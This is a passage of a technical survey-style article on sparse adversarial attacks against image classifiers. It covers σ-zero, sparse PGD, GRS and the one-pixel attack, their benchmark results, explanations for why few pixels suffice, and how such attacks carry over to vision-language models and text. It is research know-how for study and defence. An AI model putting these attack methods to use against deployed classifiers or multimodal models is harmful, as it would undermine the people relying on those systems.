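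3. Raise the threshold if the label is wrong, so that the next round removes more changes, and lower it if the label is still right.
4. Remember the adversarial image with the fewest changes so far.

The threshold is a large part of why the attack changes few pixels. Without it, the search altered every value in the picture slightly, because tiny changes add little to the smooth count.

On an undefended ImageNet ResNet-18, σ-zero changed a median of 5 of an image's 150,528 channel values. The next-best attack changed a median of 7 and took 232 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 for σ-zero. Cinà and colleagues seem to have included images that the network already misclassified, so the median for correctly classified images would be higher.

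Tests of σ-zero against fixed-budget attacks seem to disagree. At a budget of 100 channel values, Cinà and colleagues found that σ-zero changed the label of 99.7 percent of images on that ResNet-18 in 1,000 rounds, while Sparse-RS changed 89.3 percent with 2,000 queries. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts pixels rather than channel values and allows 10,000 rounds. On nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist dense attacks, σ-zero left 19 to 37 percent of the images correctly classified at k = 20, while sparse PGD, described below, left 6 to 15 percent.

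Much of the disagreement probably comes from how changes are counted, because σ-zero gains nothing by grouping its channel changes in the same few pixels. It is a strong attack on the problem it was built for, but its results are weak evidence of how it would do with a pixel budget.

### Sparse PGD: a relaxed mask

Zhong and Liu found a better way to use PGD on a fixed number of pixels. Their attack stores a colour change for every pixel, including those it isn't currently changing, and a mask with one number per pixel. It applies the colour changes only at the k pixels with the highest numbers in the mask.

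Both lists can move in small steps. Suppose k = 2 and four pixels have mask numbers 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6. The attack uses the two pixels with the highest numbers, the first and third. If the gradient raises the fourth number to 0.65, the selection stays the same, but if a later step raises it to 0.75, the fourth pixel replaces the third. Its colour change may already be large by then, whereas a new pixel in the older version of PGD starts with no colour change.

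The top-k choice has no useful slope, so Zhong and Liu leave it out when they compute the gradient for the mask. The same pixels also often stay selected for many rounds, because small steps don't change the ranking. If the selection has not changed for three rounds and the model still labels the image correctly, the attacker redraws the mask numbers at random.

The attack has two versions. The projected version updates the colours of only the k pixels in use, which refines the current set. The unprojected version updates the colours of all the pixels so that it can explore other sets. Neither version is better on every network.

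An attacker can also confine the changes to a shape with little loss of effectiveness. Zhong and Liu tested an undefended network on 500 test images from ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The network classified 83.0 percent correctly before the attack. Under their combined attacks, accuracy fell to zero with 200 freely placed pixels, to 4.0 percent with two patches of 10 by 10 pixels, and to 5.2 percent with one full row of 224 pixels.

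Limiting how much each pixel can change reduces an attack's success far more when the attack changes few pixels. When an attack changed 208 pixels in a circle by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps per channel, the same network still classified 44.2 percent of the images correctly. Allowing 64 steps reduced that to 8.8 percent. With 1,747 pixels in the shape of a letter A, 8 steps were enough to reduce it to 2.0 percent.

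### The ensemble

Zhong and Liu combined their two versions of sparse PGD with Sparse-RS in sparse-AutoAttack, which runs the unprojected version first, then the projected version, then Sparse-RS, each for up to 10,000 rounds. An image counts as broken once an attack changes its label, and the later attacks skip it.

An ensemble helps because its attacks fail on different images and networks. Sparse-RS doesn't use the gradient, so it wastes queries when the gradient would have pointed to good pixels. Sparse PGD moves to its next set of pixels whether or not the margin has fallen, so a misleading gradient can repeatedly steer it away from good sets. It does particularly badly on models trained against sparse attacks. The ensemble takes more computing time than a single attack. If one pass through the network takes one unit of time and a gradient takes two more, each round takes 1 unit for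 Sparse-RS and 3 for each of the two versions of sparse PGD. An image that survives all three attacks therefore takes 7 units per round.

### Letting the gradient propose and the margin decide

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), an attack meant to replace the ensemble. In each round, all these attacks propose a new set of pixels and values, then apply a rule for accepting it. Sparse-RS proposes at random and accepts only improvements, while sparse PGD uses the gradient to propose and accepts everything. GRS uses the gradient to propose, as sparse PGD does, but accepts only improvements, as Sparse-RS does.

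It uses two scores. The add score estimates how far the margin would fall if the attacker changed a new pixel as usefully as possible. With x for a channel's original value between 0 and 1 and g for the margin's gradient there,

add score = sum over the channels of the larger of −g × (1 − x) and g × x

The first option sets the channel fully on and the second sets it fully off, so the sign of g determines the colour. The predicted falls in the table above are add scores, on a scale of 0 to 255.

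The drop score applies to a pixel that the attack has already changed. It estimates how much that change now contributes:

drop score = −(sum over the channels of g × the change)

Carlini and Wagner used nearly the same product in 2016 to choose which pixel to freeze. A pixel with a low drop score is a good one to restore to its original value.

Both scores assume that the gradient stays the same while the pixel changes. For adding a pixel, the error has a bound:

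|real change in margin − predicted change| ≤ λ × C / 2

C is the number of channels, 3 for a colour picture, and λ is the maximum rate at which the gradient can change as the pixel changes. The bound comes from imagining the pixel moving gradually to its new colour. When it has covered a fraction t of the distance, the gradient has changed by at most λ × t × distance. Multiplying this by the distance and integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives at most λ × distance² / 2. Each channel can change by at most 1, so distance² is at most C.

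A new pixel is therefore certain to lower the margin only if its add score is above 1.5 × λ. This certainty is much easier to get in a dense attack. If each channel may change by only 8 of 255 steps, the bound for one pixel is about 1,000 times smaller, while the predicted change is only 32 times smaller.

Nobody computed λ for the networks in the study, and most deep networks have kinks where the smoothness assumption fails. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* therefore compares the predictions with real changes in the margin, at points the search reached before its 1,000th round. For adding a pixel, the correlation between predicted and real changes was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. On one robust ImageNet network, the top 0.1 percent of pixels by add score were predicted to lower the margin by 0.08,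 but they raised it by 0.05. The pixels with the largest gradients were among the least predictable.

The drop score was more reliable on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 on the robust networks and 0.43 on the standard one. The gradient's sign also helped somewhat in choosing among the eight extreme colours. It picked the best one in 26 to 36 percent of cases on the robust CIFAR-10 networks and 15 to 23 percent on ImageNet, compared with 12.5 percent by chance.

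The attack follows from these measurements:

1. Start with k random pixels in random colours, and compute the margin and its gradient. (Far from the decision boundary, the attack uses the gradient of a standard training error instead.)
2. Score every unchanged pixel for adding and every changed pixel for dropping.
3. Draw some pixels to add and the same number to drop, favouring good scores but leaving room for chance. The number starts at 0.8 × k and falls to 1.
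4. Give each new pixel the extreme colour that the gradient's signs suggest.
5. Compute the new margin. If it is lower, accept the swap. If not, return to the previous set.
6. Don't propose the same pixel again until the attack has accepted a swap or nearly run out of pixels to try.

A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the choice in step 3 is. A pixel whose score is z standard deviations above average is chosen with probability proportional to e^(z/T). For adding pixels, T is 4, so a pixel two standard deviations above average is only 1.6 times as likely to be chosen as an average one. For dropping pixels, where the score is more trustworthy, T is 1 and the ratio is 7.4.

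A high temperature limits the harm to the attack when the gradient gives useful pixels low scores. If the scores follow a bell curve and the useful pixels score one standard deviation below average, the attack at T = 4 still proposes a useful pixel at least 75 percent as often as a blind search would. At T = 1, the guaranteed minimum falls to 22 percent. In trials on two robust ImageNet networks, the attack left 13.0 and 11.0 percent of images correctly classified when the temperature for adding pixels was 1, compared with 7.4 and 7.8 percent when it was 4.

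### What the acceptance rule is worth

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* includes a calculation for a picture of 1,024 pixels, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, in which the attacker may change 20 pixels. It assumes that 50 of the pixels are helpful, that each of these lowers the margin by the same amount, and that the label changes once the set of changed pixels includes 10 of them. It also assumes that the gradient gives no information.

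An attacker who accepts every step just looks at one blind set after another. The chance that a set of 20 includes at least 10 helpful pixels is at most

(20 choose 10) × (50/1024)^10 = 184,756 × 7.7 × 10^−14 ≈ 1.4 × 10^−8

or one in about 70 million.

Now let the attacker swap one pixel at a time and keep only improvements. With j helpful pixels in the set, a swap improves it if the attacker drops one of the 20 − j unhelpful pixels and adds one of the 50 − j helpful pixels still outside. The chance is

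(20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1004

The chance of finding a helpful pixel in a given step starts at one in 20 and falls to one in 44.5 for the last helpful pixel. The average waiting times for all ten add up to about 300 steps.

The attacker knows equally little in both cases. The second takes far fewer steps because the attacker keeps each helpful pixel it finds, whereas in the first it has to find all ten at once.

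The example is idealised, since it assumes that the pixels' effects add up and that the search can't get stuck. Adding up is a fair approximation, because in the networks tested the effect of a swap had a correlation of 0.95 or more with the sum of the effects of its two halves. The example also assumes that the gradient is useless, but on most networks it is of some use, so sparse PGD does far better than one success in 70 million.

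Experiments with GRS itself give a more realistic estimate. When the attack accepted every proposal, 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points more CIFAR-10 images remained correctly classified, as did 9.1 to 24.0 points more ImageNet images at k = 50. The gradient mattered less. In an earlier version of the attack, choosing random colours instead of following the gradient's signs lowered the success rate on CIFAR-10 by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and choosing pixels without the gradient lowered it by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

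### Results on standard and robust networks

The main tests used standard networks and robust ones from RobustBench, a public collection. The robust networks had undergone adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples generated during training. These examples were dense, with a limit on either the ℓ∞ or the ℓ2 distance, so the networks were not trained on sparse attacks. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, where a lower figure means a stronger attack.

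| Network | k | Share of image | Sparse PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 5 | 0.5% | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Standard ResNet-18 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Five ℓ∞-robust networks | 20 | 2.0% | 8.7 to 10.0 | 5.8 to 16.3 | 5.2 to 8.9 | 3.1 to 8.5 |
| Four ℓ2-robust networks | 20 | 2.0% | 5.8 to 15.4 | 10.9 to 18.2 | 4.7 to 13.7 | 6.4 to 11.8 |

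On ImageNet, each network classified 1,000 images. XCiT is a transformer, a design better known from language models, and the others are convolutional. All four robust networks were trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Each cell gives the ensemble's figure, followed by GRS's.

| Network | k = 20 (0.04%) | k = 50 (0.1%) | k = 100 (0.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 17.6 / 17.2 | 2.6 / 3.3 | 0.3 / 0.9 |
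| Robust ResNet-18 | 11.4 / 10.5 | 4.2 / 4.0 | 1.3 / 1.3 |
| Robust ResNet-50, first | 19.1 / 20.3 | 7.6 / 7.7 | 3.7 / 3.0 |
| Robust ResNet-50, second | 16.9 / 16.9 | 7.6 / 6.7 | 4.6 / 3.4 |
| Robust XCiT | 46.1 / 44.6 | 28.4 / 26.4 | 14.7 / 14.5 |

Changing 50 pixels (k = 50) reduces the standard ResNet-50's robust accuracy to about 3 percent. The three robust convolutional networks do little better, and at k = 20 the robust ResNet-18 does worse. This is partly because robust accuracy also counts ordinary mistakes, and adversarial training often makes a network less accurate on unaltered pictures. XCiT is the exception, keeping 26 to 28 percent at k = 50 and about 15 percent at k = 100.

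GRS and the ensemble are close in strength. Across 18 main settings, which include models trained against sparse attacks, GRS was significantly stronger on 8, significantly weaker on 1, and level on the other 9. Its advantage is mostly speed, since it uses 3 units per round and the ensemble uses up to 7. On CIFAR-10, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, while the ensemble's three members, each run on every image, took 527 to 699.

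Even these robust accuracies are upper bounds, as Carlini and Wagner's warning about weak attacks implies. On XCiT at k = 50, GRS broke 50 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 30 that GRS missed. If an image counts as broken when either attack succeeds, robust accuracy falls to 23.4 percent at k = 50 and 11.7 percent at k = 100. A better attack would probably lower both figures further.

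The attacker's access to the model also matters, and the results on XCiT show this most clearly. Sparse-RS, a black-box attack, left accuracy at 40.3 percent at k = 50 and 34.0 percent at k = 100. Doubling the budget helped Sparse-RS little, but it let the white-box attacks roughly halve the remaining accuracy.

### What a budget of one percent means

On CIFAR-10, one percent is 10 pixels, and the attacks there use budgets above and below that. The table gives the ensemble's robust accuracy in percent for three networks, on 1,000 or 2,000 images each. A dash marks a budget the study didn't test.

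| Pixels | Share of image | Standard | One ℓ∞-robust network | One ℓ2-robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 20.6 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.5% | 5.7 | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1 | 23.6 | 31.3 |
| 15 | 1.5% | – | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| 20 | 2.0% | – | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| 30 | 2.9% | – | 0.7 | 0.0 |

An attacker can fool a standard network by changing less than one percent of the pixels. At one percent, the two robust networks still classify about a quarter and a third of the images correctly, so adversarial training against dense perturbations gives some protection against sparse attacks, though none remains at three percent.

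On ImageNet, one percent is 502 pixels, five times the largest budget in the tests of GRS. An attacker allowed to change 502 pixels could change only 100, so the robust accuracy measured at k = 100 is an upper bound at one percent too. On the images tested, robust accuracy at 502 pixels is at most 0.3 percent for the standard ResNet-50 and 11.7 percent for XCiT. XCiT's accuracy is likely to be well below that bound, because it was still falling quickly between 50 and 100 pixels.

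Zhong and Liu came closest to testing one percent at this picture size. They changed 600 pixels, or 1.2 percent, in each of 500 images, which cut the accuracy of an undefended traffic-sign network from 99.9 to 0.3 percent. Sparse-RS alone left accuracy at 18.0 percent, which again suggests that black-box attackers struggle more when there are many pixels to search. The researchers had resized all the photographs to 224 by 224 from originals of 15 to 250 pixels a side, so many had less detail than their size suggests.

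A white-box attacker can nearly always fool an undefended classifier by changing 0.1% of a photograph's pixels, so one percent is far more than the attacker usually needs.

### Models that handle pictures and text

All the counts so far come from classifiers with a fixed list of labels. Vision-language models, which can describe a picture or answer questions about it, have no such list. A successful attack on them is harder to define because the output is a sentence.

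*XSPA* (2026) describes a sparse attack on vision-language models in which the attacker may change only pixels on the picture's two diagonals, which form an X. The paper tests the attack on four CLIP-style encoders, which match pictures with captions, and six larger vision-language models. It reports that the attack substantially disrupted classification, captioning and question answering.

The X fixes the positions in advance, so the attacker can't search for the most sensitive pixels. It is also not especially small, since even two full diagonals one pixel wide contain 448 pixels, or 0.9 percent of a 224 by 224 picture. The result is evidence that sparse changes can mislead these models too, but it doesn't show whether 20 or 50 well-chosen pixels would be enough.

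## Why so few pixels are enough

An attacker can usually make a standard network mislabel a 50,176-pixel image by changing 50 pixels. Proposed explanations draw on arithmetic, geometry, training data and network design. More than one may be right, and none accounts for everything.

### Small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained dense attacks by the way many tiny pushes add up. The same arithmetic works for sparse attacks. If a score is a weighted sum of pixels, the most that an attacker can gain from one pixel is its add score from GRS, which here is just the size of its weight times the distance it can move in the harmful direction. These contributions simply add, so the best attack on k pixels takes the k largest. Any other choice leaves out a pixel that would do more than one it includes. The table gives the contributions for the four-pixel classifier when the attacker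 wants cat to overtake dog:

| Pixel | Value | Change in dog's lead per step of brightness | Room to move | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 1.3 | 56 (darker) | 72.8 |
| 2 | 231 | 1.8 | 231 (darker) | 415.8 |
| 3 | 24 | 2.0 | 24 (darker) | 48 |
| 4 | 2 | −2.0 | 253 (brighter) | 506 |

Dog leads cat by 534.7. Changing the fourth pixel alone can't quite remove that lead, but changing the second and fourth together can remove 921.8, so the smallest successful attack changes two pixels. Dog leads ship by 377.15, and changing all four pixels can remove only 372.75, so no attack can make ship overtake dog.

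Four pixels are too few for much to add up. Suppose instead that a linear classifier looks at a grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels, all at mid-brightness, so that each can move half the range either way. An attacker could shift every pixel by 1/255 of the range in the harmful direction. If all the weights have the same size, moving just 394 pixels, or 0.8 percent of the picture, as far as they will go changes the score by the same amount. If the weights follow a bell curve around zero, 93 pixels are enough, or 0.2 percent, because the 93 largest weights average more than four times the mean size. Goodfellow and colleagues changed GoogLeNet's label by shifting every pixel by about this much, so if the model were linear, we would expect an attack to need roughly tens or hundreds of pixels.

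Deep networks, however, are not linear over such distances. The tests behind GRS showed that the gradient often predicts the effect of a new pixel poorly, although the effects of separate changes nearly add up. Only this additive part of the linear explanation holds, but it is enough for a search to collect helpful pixels one by one.

### A count that ignores distance

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, tie the number of changes to the number of classes. They argue that if a network distinguishes m classes, changing about m input values should be enough to move any input into any other class. The argument needs four assumptions:

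- The network is piecewise linear. This holds for networks built on ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, whatever their depth.
- Each input value can be any real number, however large and however precise.
- There are many more input values than classes.
- The network's weights contain no unlucky coincidences, such as two equations that turn out to be the same.

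The explanation starts with a simpler model, in which 20 flat boundaries cut the space of inputs into about a million cells. An input lies on the positive or negative side of each boundary, so every cell has its own pattern of 20 signs. If an attacker moves an input far enough in one direction, the direction alone determines its signs. The attacker therefore needs a direction that changes few input values and produces the target cell's 20 signs.

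A direction that changes a single value gives only one pattern, so the input needs about 2^20, or a million, values before one of them is likely to fit. Changing two values gives 40 patterns, because they can be mixed in different proportions, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of values. By this estimate, an input of about 250 values should be enough. When Shamir and colleagues tested this with random numbers, the pairs from 250 values covered about 35 percent of the patterns, half of what independent pairs would have covered. The share rose quickly for longer inputs.

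The argument for a deep network goes like this:

1. Take an image of a 7 and any image of a 3. Draw a straight line between them through the space of images, and compute the network's scores at every point along it. The scores trace a path from those of the 7 to those of the 3.
2. Go back to the 7, choose m pixels and freeze all the others. Close to this image the network is linear, so there are m equations (one per score) in m unknowns (one per pixel).
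3. Solve the equations for the small pixel changes that move the scores a little way along the path.
4. When a ReLU switches on or off, the equations change. Solve the new ones and carry on to the end of the path.

The altered 7 has exactly the same scores as the 3, and only m pixels differ from the original. The attacker may have changed those pixels thousands of times and by huge amounts, but ℓ0 counts each pixel once. Under ℓ2, the changes would add up and the argument would fail.

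The search can get stuck at a ReLU boundary if the solution to the new equations lies back on the side it came from. Changing one extra pixel, for m + 1 in total, solves this because the equations then have a whole line of solutions, and the attacker can pick one on the far side. The search could also take ever smaller steps and never arrive. Shamir and colleagues could not rule this out, so they offer an argument and an experiment but not a full proof.

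The experiment used a small MNIST network with one hidden layer and an accuracy of 95.72 percent. Since there are ten digits, the theory predicts that changing 11 pixels is enough. Shamir and colleagues took the 11 pixels that vary most across the training images and ran a randomised version of the search up to 1,000 times. Many runs failed, but by changing the same 11 pixels they could make the network classify a 7 as each of the other nine digits. For the 3, all ten scores matched the target to two decimal places. They found no example with 10 pixels. This agrees closely with the theory, but the experiment covered only one small network.

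The second assumption is the weak point because pixel values are limited to a range. Shamir and colleagues state that their analysis therefore does not apply directly to images, and the work on SparseFool showed how much this limit can matter. The prediction is also far too high for photographs. With 1,000 classes it gives 1,001 changed values, while σ-zero needed a median of 5 on ImageNet. An attacker who wants any wrong label only has to push one score past another and does not need to match all 1,000 scores.

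Shamir and colleagues also discuss a proof by Ali Shafahi and others that does keep pixel values within the allowed range. It shows that every classifier has adversarial examples that require changing only a few pixels, a number that grows as the square root of the image size, provided that each class takes up a large share of all possible images. The square root of 50,176 is 224, so the order of magnitude is about right. But natural photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible images, most of which look like static, so the photographs could all lie far from any boundary.

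### Patterns that people do not use

Both of the explanations so far would apply to a network with random weights. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look instead at what the network has learned. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

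average of y × f(x) > 0

and robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image. Many features could be useful without being robust. A faint texture might be slightly more common in pictures of cats, for example, and an attacker could add or remove it without anyone noticing. Training rewards accuracy alone, so it gives the network no reason to prefer a cat's ears to the texture.

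Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training a network on images that all look mislabelled to a person. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, such as a dog, and picked a class at random, such as cat. They added a small, dense perturbation that made a standard network classify the image as a cat, and labelled the altered image "cat". They then trained a new network on these altered images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

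The network scored 63.3 percent, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training. If adversarial perturbations were meaningless noise, it should have scored about 10 percent, the rate of guessing. In a harsher version, the new label depended on the old one, so that all dogs, for instance, were relabeled as cats. A network that learned the visible shapes would then be wrong every time, yet accuracy was still 43.7 percent. On a restricted version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9 percent in the first version and 64.4 percent in the harsher one. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments and got 62.0 and 33.4 percent, so the effect is real, though their result for the harsher version was noticeably lower.

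This is strong evidence that the perturbations contain patterns that help classify real photographs. It also suggests that a perturbation made for one network often fools another because both have learned many of the same patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues allowed for other causes of adversarial examples, and Crawford and colleagues found one. They trained five copies of a network from different random starting points, attacked one copy, and tested the resulting images on the other four. Some of the images barely affected the other copies. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs, because they exploit a flaw specific to one set of weights. They also built mislabelled training sets from examples selected as bugs. Networks trained on these sets were no better than guessing on real photographs, with an accuracy of 11.3 percent when the labels were random and 7.8 percent in the harsher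 version.

Bugs are also fragile. After a random flip, crop, small rotation and colour shift, ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1 percent of the time, compared with 3.9 percent for bugs. The bugs went back to the right label 85.7 percent of the time.

Bugs are more common when the perturbation is small. Crawford and colleagues measured how far each attack moved the other four networks, as a fraction of the usual difference between two classes. When the attack could change every value by 3 of 255 steps, 39.6 percent of the successful examples moved the other networks by less than a tenth of that difference, compared with 0.2 percent at 8 steps.

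All of these experiments used dense perturbations, and it is unclear whether the result carries over to ten brightly coloured pixels. A faint texture across the whole picture could easily be a pattern that people overlook, but it is harder to see what regularity of real photographs a single magenta pixel could imitate. The direct test would be to repeat the mislabelling experiment with a k-pixel attack.

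The limited evidence on the learned-feature explanation concerns where the changed pixels fall. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022), a thesis by SparseFool's first author, reports a qualitative correlation between the positions of these pixels and the meaningful features of the image. That fits the explanation, but the correlation could also arise because the network is more sensitive to changes on the object. The changes don't have to fall on the object, since LaVAN's patches fooled Inception v3 when placed in a corner of the image. The explanation is therefore plausible for sparse attacks but largely untested.

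### How one pixel reaches the last layer

A convolutional network processes a picture through small windows, often 3 by 3 pixels, and each layer processes the previous layer's output in the same way. One changed pixel can therefore affect a 3 by 3 block after the first layer, 5 by 5 after the second, and 33 by 33 after the sixteenth. If the pixel is in the middle, that last block covers a whole CIFAR-10 picture, which is 32 by 32. Many networks also shrink the picture between layers, which makes the change spread faster. This shows only that the change can reach everywhere, and it might have faded to nothing by then.

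In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) measured whether the effect of changing one pixel fades as it passes through a network. They ran the original and altered images through a ResNet, subtracted one set of internal values from the other at each layer, and plotted the largest difference at each position. In a successful attack, the difference began as a dot, spread from layer to layer, and strongly affected more than a quarter of the positions in the last layer. Some differences were close to the largest value the original image had produced in that layer.

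Failed attacks looked much the same as successful ones. In one, the change faded away. In another, it spread as strongly as in the successful attacks, and the network's confidence that it saw a horse fell from 99 to 52 percent, not quite enough to change the label. In a third, it also spread strongly, but the confidence fell only from 100 to 99 percent. Averages over 318 successful and 682 failed attacks were hard to tell apart, except that the successful pixels lay closer to the centre of the picture. A change has to reach the last layer to affect the label, but evidently it can get there at full strength and still shift the output in a direction that leaves the label the same.

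Vargas and Su also moved successful changes to other positions. They took 1,638 successful attacks on the ResNet and 2,934 on LeNet, a much older and smaller network, and made the same change to a different pixel:

| Position of the changed pixel | ResNet | LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixel anywhere | 3.1% | 4.9% |
| Random one of the eight neighbours | 31.3% | 33.1% |

They conclude that the weakness lies in a small region of the picture, because neighbouring pixels fall in many of the same windows. The comparison with random pixels supports this, but about two thirds of the attacks failed when moved to a neighbouring pixel. A window gives each of its positions a different weight, so a shift of one pixel can undo the attack even inside a vulnerable region.

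### Do the changes have to be large?

So far we have assumed that the attacker makes a few large changes. Networks may be especially weak against such changes, or attackers may make them only because they have to change few pixels.

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, study distances between ℓ1 and ℓ2. The ℓp distance raises every change to the power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root. For a linear score, and ignoring the limits on pixel values, the best attack of a given ℓp size makes each change proportional to

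|gradient|^(1/(p − 1))

If two values have gradients of 2 and 1, an attacker using p = 2 changes the first twice as much as the second. At p = 1.5 the ratio is 4 to 1, and at p = 1.1 it is 1,024 to 1. At p = 1 the whole change goes to the first. The gradients are the same in every case, so the attack becomes more concentrated only because of the choice of distance. In tests on convolutional networks and transformers, Duhme and colleagues found that values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between sparse and smooth perturbations, and that the usual choices of 1 and 2 were seldom the best.

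Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested this question on real attacks in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*. They gave the attacker a fixed ℓ1 budget of 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet images, on a scale where switching one channel value from fully off to fully on counts as 1. Then they capped how far any single value could move and tightened the cap in stages, from 64 of 255 brightness steps down to 2. The attacks could use the budget freed by the cap to change other values.

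The experiments covered three attacks on six standard models. The cap chosen for each of the 18 combinations was the tightest limit on pixel changes that kept at least 95 percent of the uncapped attack's success. Every cap was 32 of 255 steps or less, and some were as low as 2. The median attack kept 97 percent of its success, while its largest pixel change shrank by 80 percent.

Shirian and colleagues measured how far the perturbation had spread by its effective support, which is the square of the ℓ1 size divided by the square of the ℓ2 size. Ten equal changes give an effective support of 10. One change of 1 and nine of 0.1 give 3.3, because the single large change makes up most of the total. The median effective support nearly tripled under the caps.

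Shirian and colleagues reran one of the attacks without its cap on how far each channel value could change, but kept the total change to each image the same. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the uncapped attack had an effective support of 215 channel values, compared with 1,770 for the capped one. Capped attacks work better, though, when they account for the cap from the start. On CIFAR-10, two attacks both reached success rates of about 92 percent when they worked within a 16-step cap throughout, but only 47 and 4 percent when their finished perturbations were cut down to 16 steps.

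Standard networks are about as weak against large changes in a few pixels as against slight changes in several times as many. Even the spread-out attack is fairly sparse, since 1,770 values are only 1.2 percent of the 150,528 in the picture. This also helps explain the earlier result that a limit of 8 steps protected a network much better when the attack could change only 208 pixels, because the attacker couldn't make up for the smaller changes by changing more pixels.

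The 97 percent probably overstates the capped attacks' performance slightly, because the uncapped attacks were weaker than they could have been. On one transformer, success rose from 63.5 to 78.75 percent when Shirian and colleagues imposed a cap of 32 steps. Every perturbation allowed under the cap was also available to the uncapped attack, so the uncapped attack must have missed some that would have worked.

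Results were less uniform for adversarially trained models. On the two XCiT models, which were trained against small changes to every pixel, the strongest attack tested lost more than 5 percent of its success under every cap. This would be expected if such training protects a network against slight changes but leaves it more exposed to large ones. However, a second attack on the ImageNet version kept its full success rate at a cap of 4 steps, though that rate was only 6 percent of images.

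### Which explanations need an image

For the effects to add up, the input must have many parts, each part must have room to change, and the parts must contribute more or less separately to the score. The input doesn't have to be an image. The more parts there are, the smaller the share an attacker has to change, which is why the percentages are much lower for photographs than for MNIST digits.

The learned-feature explanation could also apply beyond images. Any collection of training data may contain patterns that predict the label but that people don't use, and a network trained only for accuracy will learn them. However, the experiments that support this explanation are all on images.

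Shamir and colleagues' argument applies to any piecewise-linear network, whatever its inputs represent, but it requires inputs that can vary continuously and without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so they do not meet the second condition. Tokens meet neither, because they come from a fixed list and an attacker cannot follow the path by moving in small steps from one word towards another.

The effect of a changed pixel spreads gradually from a dot to a whole layer in convolutional networks because each layer combines values only within small windows. In a transformer, distant parts of the input can interact within a single layer, so a local change can affect distant positions without spreading through many layers first.

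The result on capped attacks is the one that depends most on the inputs being images. An attacker can change a pixel by only 2 steps out of 255, and so can replace a few conspicuous changes with many faint ones. This trade isn't possible in text, because any change to a token replaces it with a different token, which is a conspicuous change.

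## The case that text edits are the same phenomenon

Sparse image attacks, like text edits, don't make slight changes. CornerSearch, Sparse-RS and GRS all replace a pixel with one of eight extreme colours, in effect treating it as a letter from an eight-letter alphabet. Researchers often say that image attacks don't carry over to text because a word can't be changed slightly. This is a good reason for dense attacks, but it doesn't apply to sparse ones. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (Barham and Feizi, 2019) makes the link explicitly, citing ℓ0 attacks and the one-pixel attack and saying that its method "extends these sparsified attacks into the natural language domain".

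### A text as a row of positions

Each position in a text holds one token from a fixed vocabulary. A computer can store each token as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other token. If the vocabulary is "dull", "slow", "fine" and "great", then "dull" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and "fine" is (0, 0, 1, 0). Replacing "dull" with "fine" adds (−1, 0, 1, 0) to the vector. This changes two entries at a single position, just as a new colour can change three channel values in one pixel.

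| | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Position | pixel | token, or character |
| Allowed values | any colour (many sparse attacks use only eight) | any entry in the vocabulary |
| ℓ0 distance | number of pixels changed | number of tokens replaced |
| Possible changes to one position | 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 for a CIFAR-10 picture | about 710,000 for a 71-word review and 10,000 words |

Replacing m tokens gives an ℓ0 distance of m, counted in positions. If tokens are represented as one-hot vectors, the ℓ1 distance is 2m, the ℓ2 distance is the square root of 2m, and the ℓ∞ distance is 1. The four distances can rank image perturbations differently, but ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 all rank text edits by the number of tokens replaced, and ℓ∞ is the same for every edit. A limit on ℓ∞ would therefore allow either every replacement or none, so real text has no counterpart to dense noise, which changes many pixels slightly.

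Dense noise is possible inside the network because it converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can vary continuously. Earlier methods added noise to the embedding of every word. Barham and Feizi kept only the largest changes and moved each of those words towards a single neighbouring word. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds a text easier to predict. Film reviews scored 117.93 before any change, 122.53 with noise on every word, and 119.02 with the sparse method. The sparse changes evidently stayed closer to normal text, but the method also restricted the direction of each change, so sparsity may not explain all of the improvement.

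Insertions fit the mapping less neatly, because an extra word near the start of a text shifts every later word by one, and a position-by-position count could show hundreds of changes. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) instead use the Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. They adapted a training method for image encoders that keeps the embedding of an altered picture close to that of the original, replacing the picture with a sentence and the ℓ∞ limit with a Levenshtein limit of k.

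### The Jacobian method on film reviews

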